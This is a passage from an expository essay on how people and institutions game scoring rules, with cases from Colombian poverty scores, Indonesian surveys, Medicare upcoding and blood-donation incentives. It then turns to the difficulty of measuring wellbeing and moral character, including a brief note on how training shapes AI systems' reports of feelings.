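| 64 and 46 | 58.6 | 56.8 | Climbs to a true total of 61.9 | Accepted |
| 66 and 48 | 60.6 | 58.8 | Climbs without needing to | Accepted |

The first two applicants do well in the interview, so they overrate their chances and put in too little effort. The other two do better in the exam and work harder than they need to.

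Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that such mistakes can hurt the decision-maker, even though they make people worse at gaming. If the applicants who stop short are mostly qualified and those who overshoot are mostly unqualified, the school makes more errors than it would if everyone understood the rule perfectly. Publishing the weights may therefore not be enough, because applicants to a bank or school must still work out the consequences themselves. The Kenyan participants' calculator helped by showing the payment for each choice.

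People also respond when they know nothing about a rule except that a machine will apply it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed that an AI rather than a human would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional. The researchers attribute this to a widespread belief that AI values analytical qualities. Because many people share this belief, it moves them in the same direction, whereas random misunderstandings would partly cancel out across a population. An employer could therefore change how applicants present themselves just by announcing that it uses AI, even if its system gives no weight to analytical qualities.

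### Why perfect calculation makes a poor model

These results matter for theory because many of its conclusions depend on everyone responding perfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) call such conclusions brittle in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*.

If everyone responded perfectly to a cutoff, each person would either climb exactly to it or stay put, so there should be a cluster of people at the cutoff and a gap just below it. This should happen even if climbing is harder for some people than for others, because the difficulty affects who climbs but not where they stop. Real data often don't show this pattern. American credit scores from 2003, for example, showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best rates. Lenders also used other information and other cutoffs, which could explain part of the smoothness.

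Scores on New York's high-school exams showed jumps at the pass marks while teachers could adjust their own students' results. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading, although students still had strong reasons to pass. Teachers knew the cutoff and could control the score exactly, while students could influence it only imprecisely, by studying. The perfect model may therefore suit features that people control precisely, such as the number of books at home, better than exam results.

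The second problem is that a stable cutoff can disappear if even a few people don't respond. In the earlier example, qualified applicants start above 60 and people can climb up to 10 points. If scores are evenly spread and everyone responds, any cutoff from 65 to 70 is stable. At 70, for instance, everyone who started between 60 and 70 moves up to the cutoff, so the new data contain no qualified applicants below it.

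Suppose that 10% of people never change their scores. At a cutoff of 70, the data include some people between 60 and 70, all of them qualified, so retraining lowers the cutoff to 60. Unqualified people then climb to 60, and retraining raises the cutoff in small steps to keep them out. At about 64.7, rejecting the group at the cutoff would lower accuracy overall, so the cutoff drops back to 60 and the cycle repeats. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in a general version of this setting, no stable cutoff exists if some people respond perfectly and a random share of the population doesn't respond.

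The third problem is social burden, the burden on qualified people. The researchers consider a wide range of models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and a lower cutoff never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Under mild further assumptions, the perfect model has the highest optimal cutoff of these models, and therefore the highest social burden. In the example, the best cutoff is 70 if everyone responds. If more than half of the applicants never respond, the best cutoff is 60, because raising it further would reject more qualified people than unqualified ones.

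### Adding noise, or adding psychology

In the noisy response model proposed by Jagadeesan and colleagues, each person misperceives the rule by a random amount, then responds perfectly to the rule they think they face. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the cutoff is 70 and σ is 2, for example, about two-thirds of people would believe the cutoff is between 68 and 72. Some people would stop short of the real cutoff, and others would go further than they needed to.

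This noise removes the cluster at the cutoff and the gap below it. The data then change gradually as the cutoff moves, and the researchers prove that a locally stable rule exists, meaning that no small adjustment would make the rule perform better on the data it produces. Such a rule exists even when some people don't respond. In their simulations, more noise led to a lower optimal cutoff and a lower social burden. A decision-maker would need to estimate σ as well as the manipulation costs, but could estimate σ by asking a sample of people what they believe the rule is.

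The researchers cite an early draft of the Kenya study as evidence for noisy responses, because people's behaviour varied widely even when they could see the rule. But that variation could have causes other than misperception, since phone use changes from week to week for many reasons and some people can change theirs more easily than others. In the user studies, people consistently underestimated the most important feature, so their errors also fit poorly with noise centred on the truth.

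Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, model systematic errors instead, using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. In their model, people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and exaggerate small probabilities. A rule designed for perfectly rational people may then defend against manipulation that never happens, which the paper calls over-defence, or allow for less manipulation than occurs, which is under-defence.

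Both failures can occur in the example with a cutoff of 70. If effort feels twice as hard as it is, the rule rejects qualified applicants who started between 60 and 65, as it did when effort really was twice as hard for one group. If fear of rejection makes acceptance feel worth 3 units instead of 2, people raise their scores by up to 15 points, and the rule admits unqualified applicants who started between 55 and 60.

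Lv and colleagues attribute both kinds of response partly to the same bias, since people may fear losing effort or losing a place. A school therefore can't use prospect theory alone to decide whether to lower its cutoff to 65 or raise it to 75. It would have to measure how much its own applicants respond to the cutoff.

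## What carries over to scoring wellbeing

Many governments score one part of wellbeing when they decide who is poor enough for help. Where few people have payslips or tax records, interviewers ask about schooling, housing and possessions, and the government estimates each household's needs from the answers. Models of strategic classification fit these scores well because an inspector could check most of the answers and the programmes often have a fixed cutoff.

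### Colombia's cutoff of 47

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities ran a survey called the Census of the Poor, which gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. A city family that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but local officials organised the interviews and processed the answers. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied the records of about 18 million people.

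At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held more interviews around local elections. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials. From 1998 on, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over the years. To check for other causes, the researchers applied the same formula to ordinary household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no effect on anyone's benefits. The gap didn't appear in any of them, so the recession of 1999 can't explain it.

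Most of the scores were correctly calculated from the recorded answers, which suggests that people had changed the answers rather than the scores. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. About 97% of them scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They came from different neighbourhoods, but they were all listed with the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31.

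The gap at the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were close, but only in the six months before the vote. This suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for support. Some families also cheated, reportedly by hiding possessions or borrowing children. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. Some of them may have needed the help, in which case the cheating corrected a mistake in the formula.

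The manipulation also makes the programme harder to evaluate. For example, the Wisconsin study's method works only if nobody can choose which side of a cutoff a person falls on. Colombia wrote a new questionnaire for its second census, which started in 2003, and kept the formula secret.

### Indonesia's hidden televisions

Indonesia has always kept its formula secret, but households can see which questions the interviewers ask. In *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) worked with the government to test whether a question alone changes behaviour. During the country's 2015 census of 25 million poorer households, interviewers asked about flat-screen televisions in a random half of the provinces and about the number of rooms in the other half.

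About six months later, a separate national survey asked about televisions in every province. Households in the provinces where the census had asked about them were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning one, a drop of 16%. The difference had disappeared a year later.

Sales figures from shops showed no matching fall. Sales would have had to drop by 62% to explain the survey results, and the researchers calculate that at least 94% of the change was in what people reported. Families in the school example bought real books to raise their scores, but the Indonesian households could change theirs more easily, by keeping the television and not mentioning it.

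Questions about rooms, toilets and phone SIM cards had no detectable effect. An interviewer can see the rooms and the toilet, but a television can be hidden. Banerjee and colleagues also estimate that if the formula had counted televisions, denying one would have raised many owners' chances of qualifying by 12 percentage points, more than changing any of the other three answers. The formula didn't use the new questions, but households had no way of knowing that.

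### When someone else changes the record

The basic model assumes that the person who pays for a change also benefits from it. In Colombia, an official could change a family's answers to win votes, perhaps without the family knowing. The official's best response depends on the official's own costs and benefits. For n records, it is the set of altered answers y₁, …, yₙ that maximises

v × (number of people accepted) − K − [c(x₁, y₁) + … + c(xₙ, yₙ)],

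where v is what each acceptance is worth to the official, K is the cost of learning the formula, and c is the cost of changing one record.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning the formula costs K = 100, each change to a record costs 0.1, and acceptance is worth 2 to a family but only 0.5 to a mayor. No family would spend 100 to gain 2. The mayor, however, gains 0.4 on each record and recovers the 100 after 250 records. Secrecy therefore protects less against an organisation that controls many records than against people acting alone.

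Penalties must also fall on whoever made the change. Suppose the agency removes any family whose record turns out to be false. The mayor then loses only the 0.5 that the family was worth, so by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's condition the agency would have to detect 80% of the false records to make cheating unprofitable. If the mayor also pays a fine of 19.5 for each false record the agency detects, a detection rate of 2% is enough.

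American health insurance has the same structure on a much larger scale. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers more for members with more recorded illnesses. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, projects that these members' risk scores will be about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar people in the traditional programme. The government reduces all the insurers' scores by 5.9%, which still leaves them about 4% higher, at a cost of $22 billion.

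Part of the gap comes from more complete records rather than false ones, and its size is disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for a group that supports the private plans, cites a government analysis that puts the gap at only 1.5–2%.

Some cases clearly involved false records. According to WUSF's *The Villages Health's $541 million settlement highlights the cost of 'upcoding'* (2026), a group of clinics added diagnoses to patients' files months after treatment, then admitted it and agreed to pay $541.5 million. Audits can catch such changes because a diagnosis should have evidence behind it. One allegation against Aetna, described in TechTarget's *Aetna to pay $117.7M to settle Medicare Advantage false claims case*, is that it reported morbid obesity in people whose recorded body mass index didn't support it. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of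 upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that federal audits of two other plans found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

The 5.9% reduction works like changing the constant in the scholarship example, so it would fully correct the scores only if every insurer inflated them equally. In 2024, however, 16% of members were in plans whose scores were inflated by less than the reduction, while eight insurers' scores were more than 20% too high on average. The economist Michael Geruso recommends giving less weight to the conditions easiest to manipulate, according to UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015). Frankel and Kartik's analysis leads to the same advice. The government has since introduced a new formula designed to reduce the effect of such differences, and MedPAC estimates that it narrowed the gap by 2.9 percentage points in each of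 three years.

### Finding the worst offenders

An insurer that reports a lot of illness may simply have sick members. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, model an insurer that chooses what share d of its members to report as having a certain disease. It maximises

R(d) − λc(d − d*),

where R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, d* is the true share, and λ measures how reluctant the insurer is to game.

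In their example, the payment equals the reported share and the cost is λ times the square of the exaggeration, so an insurer does best by exaggerating by 1/(2λ). An insurer with a λ of 10 and a true share of 5% reports 10%. A more honest insurer, with a λ of 30 and a true share of 12%, reports about 13.7%. An auditor who looked only at the reports would investigate the second insurer, even though the first exaggerated more.

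Nobody can calculate λ without knowing the true share. Chang and colleagues prove that an auditor can still rank insurers by estimating what each would report for the same group of people. In simulations with 20 agents, seven audits guided by this approach caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a standard method for finding unusual cases.

The ranking is valid only if the data include every relevant difference between the insurers' members and any remaining difference in reporting is gaming. If one insurer's doctors are better at finding the disease, the method will wrongly count that as gaming. When the researchers ranked American states by how readily their healthcare providers diagnosed diabetes, the ranking's correlations with the share of for-profit providers, a suspected cause of gaming, were weak, and most could have been due to chance.

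### Choosing whom to measure

A third party can also improve a score without changing any record, by avoiding the people who would lower it. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rates after heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see signs of illness that weren't in the data.

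Suppose a hospital has 100 candidates for surgery who look alike in the records. The doctors know that 80 have a 2% risk of dying after surgery, while the other 20 have a 10% risk with surgery and a 20% risk without it. If the hospital operates on everyone, an average of 3.6 patients die, and its published death rate is 3.6%. If it turns away the 20 high-risk patients, the published rate falls to 2%, but an average of 5.6 of the original 100 die.

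Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem in *Is More Information Better?* by studying all older patients admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little choice about whom to admit. The researchers compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. After the states began publishing death rates, surgery shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose, and outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Publishing the rates also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but not enough to make up for the harm, at least in the short run. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the published figures had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

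Measures of happiness would be open to the same tactic. A counselling service paid according to its clients' average life satisfaction could raise the average by ending treatment with its unhappiest clients. An evaluator would have to follow everyone who asked for help, including those the service turned away.

### An answer with nothing behind it

Researchers commonly ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. Suppose a council offers help to everyone who answers 4 or less, and also pays care homes a bonus based on their residents' average answer. People who want the help have a reason to answer low, and care homes have a reason to get their residents to answer high.

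The council uses residents' answers both as the feature it scores and as its only direct record of the target. A bank can eventually compare a credit score with repayments, but the council can compare an answer only with other answers. Suppose the residents of one home would normally answer 5, but say 8 because the manager asked them to. A model trained on their answers will predict 8 and appear to make no errors. Retraining can't reveal the exaggeration, because the new answers contain it too.

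It also takes no more effort to answer 3 instead of 7 than to tell the truth, and under Hardt and colleagues' theory the best rule ignores any feature that people can change without effort or discomfort. Many people do feel bad about lying. In Indonesia, only about one television owner in six seems to have hidden owning one, even though doing so was easy. But a rule that relies on this reluctance rewards the people who are least bothered by lying.

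The council can't solve this with inspections. An Indonesian inspector could lift the tarpaulin and find the television, but no visit can establish that a resident's 8 is really a 5. A change in scores can also mislead without anyone lying. Someone who has grown used to chronic pain may now rate their life an 8 when they would once have rated the same life a 5. Whether their wellbeing has improved depends on whether wellbeing means more than being satisfied, and philosophers and policymakers disagree about that.

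### The best weight for an answer that is easy to change

The scholarship example gives a sense of how little such an answer would be worth to a decision-maker. There, k measured how much people differ in their ability to manipulate, compared with how much they differ in the target. It is a ratio of variances, so if changing the score becomes ten times easier for everyone, k becomes 100 times as large. If a test has a k of 10, a survey answer that is ten times easier to change has a k of 1,000. An error of 1 is no better than ignoring the score:

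| k | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.323 | 0.567 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.887 | 1,000 |

With a k of 1,000, even the best rule of this kind would leave the council with only about 11% less error than if it ignored the answers. Taking the answers at face value would be a thousand times worse than ignoring them. Retraining wouldn't help either, because the weight would end up alternating between about 0.999 and 0.001.

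The value of 1,000 is only an illustration, and a population of mostly honest people could have a much lower k. The formula also doesn't account for exaggerated answers piling up at 0 or 10.

Unlike the college, the council has no later grades from which to work out k. It could instead run an experiment like the one in Kenya. It would survey one random group with nothing at stake and tell another that their answers will count with a weight of w. If ability and wellbeing are uncorrelated, the variance of the second group's answers should be 1 + kw² times that of the first. With a k of 1,000 and a weight of 0.05, it would be 3.5 times as large. This would show how much people exaggerate overall, but not who does it.

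### Happiness as an official target

The economists Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus warned in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (2013) that people could no longer trust a national happiness index once the government had made raising it a goal. Even if the government targeted only the national average and scored no individuals, citizens would have a reason to answer strategically, and the government would have a reason to manipulate the index. They argue that governments should instead create conditions in which people can pursue happiness in their own way, and treat happiness research as one contribution to public debate.

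This warning applies more strongly to governments than to respondents. In a survey of 10,000 people, someone who answers 0 instead of 7 to embarrass the government lowers the average by 0.0007 points. That is too little to justify much effort, though some people might still do it as a protest. The government has far more influence because it can change the wording or order of the questions, or the groups it surveys. The greater danger therefore comes from a third party, as it did in Colombia.

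Supporters of wellbeing policy, such as the economist Richard Layard, want governments to choose policies by how much they raise life satisfaction for each pound spent. That doesn't require anyone's benefits to depend on their own survey answers. An independent statistics office can also ask the questions, as the Office for National Statistics does in Britain.

Another argument for measuring happiness is that the usual alternatives are also targets. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) describes income and GDP as imperfect stand-ins for wellbeing, which tends to rise with the logarithm of income. On that pattern, an increase in income from $10,000 to $20,000 is associated with the same gain in wellbeing as one from $50,000 to $100,000, although the second adds five times as much to GDP. In Braganza's model, competition corrupts a measure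 without making it worthless, and the corruption settles at a level that depends on how informative the measure is about the goal and how much people care about the goal for its own sake.

### Low stakes and independent surveys

People's answers to questions about their wellbeing contain useful information when little depends on them. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), followed tens of thousands of people in three countries. Those who reported lower satisfaction with a job, a partner or a neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later. Researchers can use these later departures to check a whole population's answers, though not one person's. The check might stop working if the answers brought rewards, since people could then exaggerate without changing their plans.

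Taking data collection away from the interested party would have prevented much of the manipulation in Colombia, where the local officials who processed the answers could also gain votes. It wouldn't stop a care home manager from coaching residents before an interviewer arrives, and respondents may still not feel free to be honest. In Indonesia, people hid their televisions in a survey that had no connection to benefits, and the agencies that allocated benefits couldn't identify the respondents. People apparently didn't know this or didn't believe it.

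Randomised trials can help evaluators test whether a programme works. If people with and without the programme all overstate their satisfaction by 1 point, the difference between the groups is still correct. But participants who want the programme to continue may exaggerate more than the others. The evaluator can reduce this risk by running the survey separately and not linking it to the programme.

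### Rewarding truthful answers without checking them

Some researchers have tried to make honesty pay even when nobody can verify an answer. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Dražen Prelec asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns

log(actual share of people who gave it / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted therefore earn the most. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

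The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone in a large town knows that either 80% or 40% of residents are satisfied with their lives, and considers both equally likely at first. Satisfied people see their own satisfaction as a sign that the higher figure is right, so they predict 67%, while dissatisfied people predict 50%. Satisfied people therefore expect others to underestimate how common satisfaction is, and dissatisfied people expect the opposite. If everyone else is honest, the average scores that people can expect for their answers are:

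| True feeling | Expected score for the truth | Expected score for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | +0.05 | −0.28 |
| Dissatisfied | +0.11 | −0.19 |

Prelec proves that honesty is a Nash equilibrium under these conditions, so nobody gains by lying if everyone else tells the truth. He also proves that no other equilibrium gives higher scores for the answers. The proof requires many respondents who start from the same beliefs, and people with the same feeling must draw the same conclusion from that feeling.

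The example also has no outside rewards. Suppose the council gives $100 to everyone who claims to be dissatisfied. A satisfied person expects to score about 0.33 more for the truth than for a lie, so each unit of score must be worth at least $306 to make honesty pay. If 80% of the town turns out to be satisfied, each satisfied person then receives about $73 for an honest answer, while each dissatisfied person loses about $181. Even with the $100, the people the council wanted to help end up $154 worse off than their satisfied neighbours. (These amounts leave out the payment for accurate predictions, which can be small.)

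The townspeople could also lie together. If everyone claims to be dissatisfied and predicts that everyone else will too, the actual and predicted shares are equal, so each person scores zero and collects $100. If everyone is honest, a satisfied person expects only about $14.

The method may work better when people have no strong reason to lie. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used it in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told one group that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were according to the method. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Few people in either group admitted it, and respondents had to trust the researchers' claim that honest answers would increase the donation.

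Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), pays people according to how well their answer predicts someone else's. The original version requires the designer to know how honest people's answers are related. The designer could plausibly know this when two people rate the same thing, such as the food in a care home. But nobody else experiences a resident's life, so another resident's answer is weak evidence of whether that resident is lonely.

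Like the truth serum, peer prediction has equilibria in which people coordinate on uninformative answers. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction in an online experiment and found that participants learned to coordinate on such answers. Most participants who were not paid this way were consistently truthful. A council running a low-stakes survey might therefore get worse answers by paying for honesty.

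### The gaming problem for AI systems

Researchers who ask whether an AI system has feelings face an extreme form of the same difficulty, because training can produce the signs they would look for. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem in their essay *What Has Feelings?* (2023). An injured animal tending its wound is some evidence of pain, partly because the animal didn't learn the behaviour from human descriptions of pain. A language model learns from huge amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so it can produce convincing reports of pain whether or not it feels anything, and without intending to deceive anyone. The company that trains it is in the position of the care home manager, since it can train the model to report contentment or to deny having feelings. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch recommends looking for evidence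 in how a system processes information rather than in its reports. That would avoid relying on reports that training can shape, but it requires a theory of which internal processes matter for feeling, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

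## What carries over to scoring moral quality

A council can check a resident's answer about life satisfaction only against other answers. There is more evidence of moral quality, because many good and bad acts have witnesses or records. Blood banks record who gave blood, and soup kitchen staff see who comes to serve. How much this evidence helps a decision-maker depends on whether the score is meant to track conduct, character or motive.

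### Conduct, character and motive

Conduct is what a person does. Character is a person's settled tendency to act, notice and feel in certain ways across many situations. Motive is the reason for a particular act. Two volunteers who each serve ten meals one evening show the same conduct, even if one is generous every day and the other came to meet people.

The defences work best for conduct. Suppose a town gives a benefit worth 1 unit to anyone who volunteers for ten hours providing meals. Volunteering takes effort worth 0.6 units, and forging a timesheet takes effort worth 0.1. Without checks, residents do best by forging. If a forger who is caught loses 2 units, then by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's condition the town needs to detect only a quarter of the forgeries for residents to volunteer instead and provide the meals.

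Even a score for conduct covers only the acts that someone records. A resident who would have spent those ten hours looking after a sick neighbour now has a reason to do something that earns points instead. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* describes a similar shift at Red Cross blood drives in Ohio, where part of the increase at drives that offered rewards came from nearby drives that didn't. To detect such a shift, the town would have to measure all the help people give, including help that earns no points.

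Character is harder to score because it shows in what people do when they expect no reward, and a scheme that rewards more kinds of acts leaves fewer occasions to see it. Motive is even harder to score. An inspector can confirm that a volunteer served the meals, but no independent fact would establish why, just as none would establish whether someone feels content.

### Good acts done for points

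Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant thinks the act is right but has no moral worth, because the shopkeeper didn't do it from duty. Julia Markovits proposes a broader test in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), under which an act has moral worth if the person did it for the reasons that make it right. Someone who gives blood because patients need it passes this test even if they never think about duty, while someone who does it only for points fails, because points aren't what makes giving blood right.

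The same act can therefore count as improvement when the target is conduct and as gaming when the target is character. The town's rule incentivises improvement, under Miller and colleagues' causal definition, if the target is the number of meals served. If the target is generosity, and residents are no more generous than before, their response is gaming because it changes the feature but not the target.

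An older view of rewards is more hopeful. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that people can want virtue first as a means to something else and later for itself. If so, people who start by gaming a score may end up improving, much as the agents in Huang and colleagues' simulation gained real skill after cheating to advance.

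Some good conduct outlasts its reward. IZA World of Labor reports that teachers in rural Indian education centres missed fewer classes while a programme monitored them and rewarded attendance, and also after it ended. This is evidence of a lasting change in conduct, but it doesn't show that the teachers came to value attendance for its own sake, as Aristotle thought a fully virtuous person values good acts.

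### How a reward hides altruism

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, model what happens when people care about their reputation for goodness and others have to guess at their motives. Each person chooses an amount a of some good act, such as hours of volunteering, to maximise

(vₐ + v_y·y)a − C(a) + μₐE(vₐ | a, y) − μ_yE(v_y | a, y).

Here vₐ is the person's altruism, v_y is how much they value money (their greed), y is the reward per hour, and C(a) is the cost of the effort. The last two terms are about image. E(vₐ | a, y) is how altruistic observers think the person is after seeing a and y, and μₐ is how much the person cares about that. The final term is the equivalent for greed. The observer can also be the person's own later self, who remembers what they did better than why they did it.

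A simple case has C(a) = a²/2, altruism and greed that are unrelated and normally distributed, and nobody who minds seeming greedy, so that μ_y is zero. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Each person volunteers for vₐ + y·v_y hours, plus some extra hours for the sake of their image.
2. Observers know the reward and can work out the extra hours, so the act reveals the sum vₐ + y·v_y. They can't see how much of that sum is altruism.
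3. With no reward, the sum is just vₐ, and the act reveals altruism exactly. With a reward, altruism accounts for only a share ρ = 1/(1 + θ²y²) of the variance in the sum, where θ is the standard deviation of greed divided by that of altruism.
4. An extra hour therefore raises observers' estimate of a person's altruism by only ρ, so people put in μₐρ extra hours for their image.

This is the same problem as the scholarship one, with the observers in place of the college and the reward in place of the weight on the test. The formula for ρ is the same as the one for the best-fitting weight, with θ² in place of k.

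The average contribution is v̄ₐ + y·v̄_y + μₐρ, where the bars denote averages. A higher reward raises the second term and lowers the third. Bénabou and Tirole illustrate this with an average altruism of 4, an average greed of 1, a θ of 0.2 and several values of μₐ. For the highest, 14.6, the formula gives these results:

| Reward per hour | Hours from altruism and reward | Hours for image | Average total | Variance due to altruism |
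|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 14.6 | 18.6 | 100% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 19.0 | 96% |
| 3 | 7.0 | 10.7 | 17.7 | 74% |
| 7 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 15.9 | 34% |
| 13 | 17.0 | 1.9 | 18.9 | 13% |

Any reward between about 2 and 12.6 produces less volunteering than no reward. A reward of 13 produces slightly more, which may be enough if the town only wants the work done, but the town would learn very little about who is most altruistic from who volunteered most. If people cared less about their image, with μₐ below about 7.7, every increase in the reward would raise total volunteering, but each act would still become less informative about altruism.

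When people also mind seeming greedy, even a tiny reward can backfire, because it turns volunteering from something that costs money into something that pays. If μ_y is 1 and θ is 2, a reward of 0.01 lowers the average contribution by about 0.03. For people who give up paid work to volunteer, this reversal happens when the reward is close to the value of their time rather than at zero.

### Publicity and what everyone else does

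A town might publish the scores and rely on praise instead of money. In the model, this also has diminishing returns, because people differ in how much they care about their image, and observers begin to suspect that good acts are for show. Once acts are very visible, the average effect of publicity grows only as the cube root of visibility, so making acts eight times as visible doubles the effect.

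What an act reveals about a person also depends on how many other people do it. Suppose altruism is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and only the most altruistic people give to a charity. If 10% give, the givers have an average altruism of 0.95 and everyone else has an average of 0.45. If 90% give, the averages are 0.55 and 0.05. Giving is a mark of distinction in the first case and mainly a way to avoid shame in the second. A scheme that always awards the same number of points for a gift will misjudge character in at least one of these cases.

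Hidden excuses make it even harder to judge people by whether they give. If one person in five can't afford to give, and 90% of the rest do, the people who don't give have an average altruism of 0.37, instead of the 0.05 they would have if everyone could afford to. Scoring them all as selfish would be badly wrong for most of them.

### Do rewards really reduce good acts?

Economists call it crowding out when a reward weakens the motives people already had. One test of the mechanism asked 161 Princeton students to press pairs of keys on a keyboard, with each pair earning money for a charity. Some students had to tell the group afterwards how much they had raised, and some earned the same amount for themselves. For charities that they thought their fellow students approved of, the average number of pairs was:

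| | No personal pay | Personal pay |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 548 | 740 |
| In public | 822 | 702 |

Pay raised effort by about a third when people acted in private. When they acted in public, effort fell with pay, but that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. This fits the idea that a good act improves a person's image less when they are paid for it, though it doesn't show that payment reduces good acts overall.

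The best-known evidence of an overall reduction comes from blood donation. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson invited 262 Swedish students to take the health examination for new donors. Without payment, 43% agreed, compared with 33% when offered about $7, a drop that could be due to chance. Among women, the share fell from 52% to 30% with payment, but was 53% when they could give the money to a children's cancer charity. About a third of the men agreed in every condition.

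Bénabou and Tirole, who had seen an earlier draft, took this as a striking match for their model, assuming that women care more about appearing compassionate. But Mellström and Johannesson had no prior hypothesis about gender and had not designed the study to test for a gender difference. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, note that studies with more statistical power did not replicate the difference. They also pooled five randomised studies and found no clear effect of incentives. The odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with an incentive (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.63).

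Other reviews are more favourable to rewards. Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* quotes a survey of observational studies and field experiments in which 18 of 19 kinds of reward increased donations. Texas Public Radio's *A Token Gift May Encourage Gift of Life* (2013) reports that a Swiss lottery ticket raised the share of people who gave blood from about 42% to 47%, and a $10 American gift card raised it from 13% to 20%. A survey that includes observational studies can use evidence that a review of randomised trials leaves out, which may partly explain why the two disagree.

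IZA World of Labor points out that the negative findings come mostly from surveys and laboratories, where people know researchers are watching and where image should matter most. Even in the field, the results depend on details. In *Rewarding Altruism?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found that advertised rewards increased blood donations, but that people given a surprise reward were less likely to donate later than people given nothing. In *Small Quasi-Cash Rewards*, Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert report that plasma donations rose by 4.6% a month when the Belgian Red Cross reminded donors of its existing thank-you coupons, worth €1.50 each.

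Crowding out has held up better in charity collections. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that Israeli students collected less for charity when they received a small payment for it. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) repeated the experiment with 245 pairs of students. Pairs paid an amount equal to 1% of their collections again raised less than unpaid pairs. Pairs who got public recognition and heard how much the task mattered raised the most. FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* reports that a 2024 study successfully replicated an online experiment that had found crowding out in charitable giving.

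Penalties can also increase the behaviour they are meant to discourage. In Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price*, day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and the number didn't fall after the centres dropped the fine. In a later online survey about a similar situation, respondents said a fine would make them more punctual. The survey didn't reproduce the day-care result, but answers about an imaginary fine are weaker evidence than parents' behaviour under a real one.

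Researchers also disagree about where to expect the effect. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*, argue that the effect is unlikely when people already have selfish reasons to act, and give vaccination as their main example. Yet in *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), one in seven of 513 vaccine-hesitant adults would accept a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but declined when asked to consider being paid.

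A decision-maker can test whether a particular reward improves conduct by trying it on a random group and counting the acts. The same test can't show whether the reward improves motives, because a rise in donations is compatible with any mixture of generosity and greed.

### Grading character in schools

American schools have come close to scoring character directly. The psychologist Angela Duckworth developed a 12-question scale for "grit", meaning perseverance towards long-term goals, and found that people's self-ratings predicted their achievements. Policymakers became interested in using such measures to judge schools. *Measurement Matters* (Duckworth and Yeager, 2015) responded by setting out the problems with measuring personal qualities for education policy.

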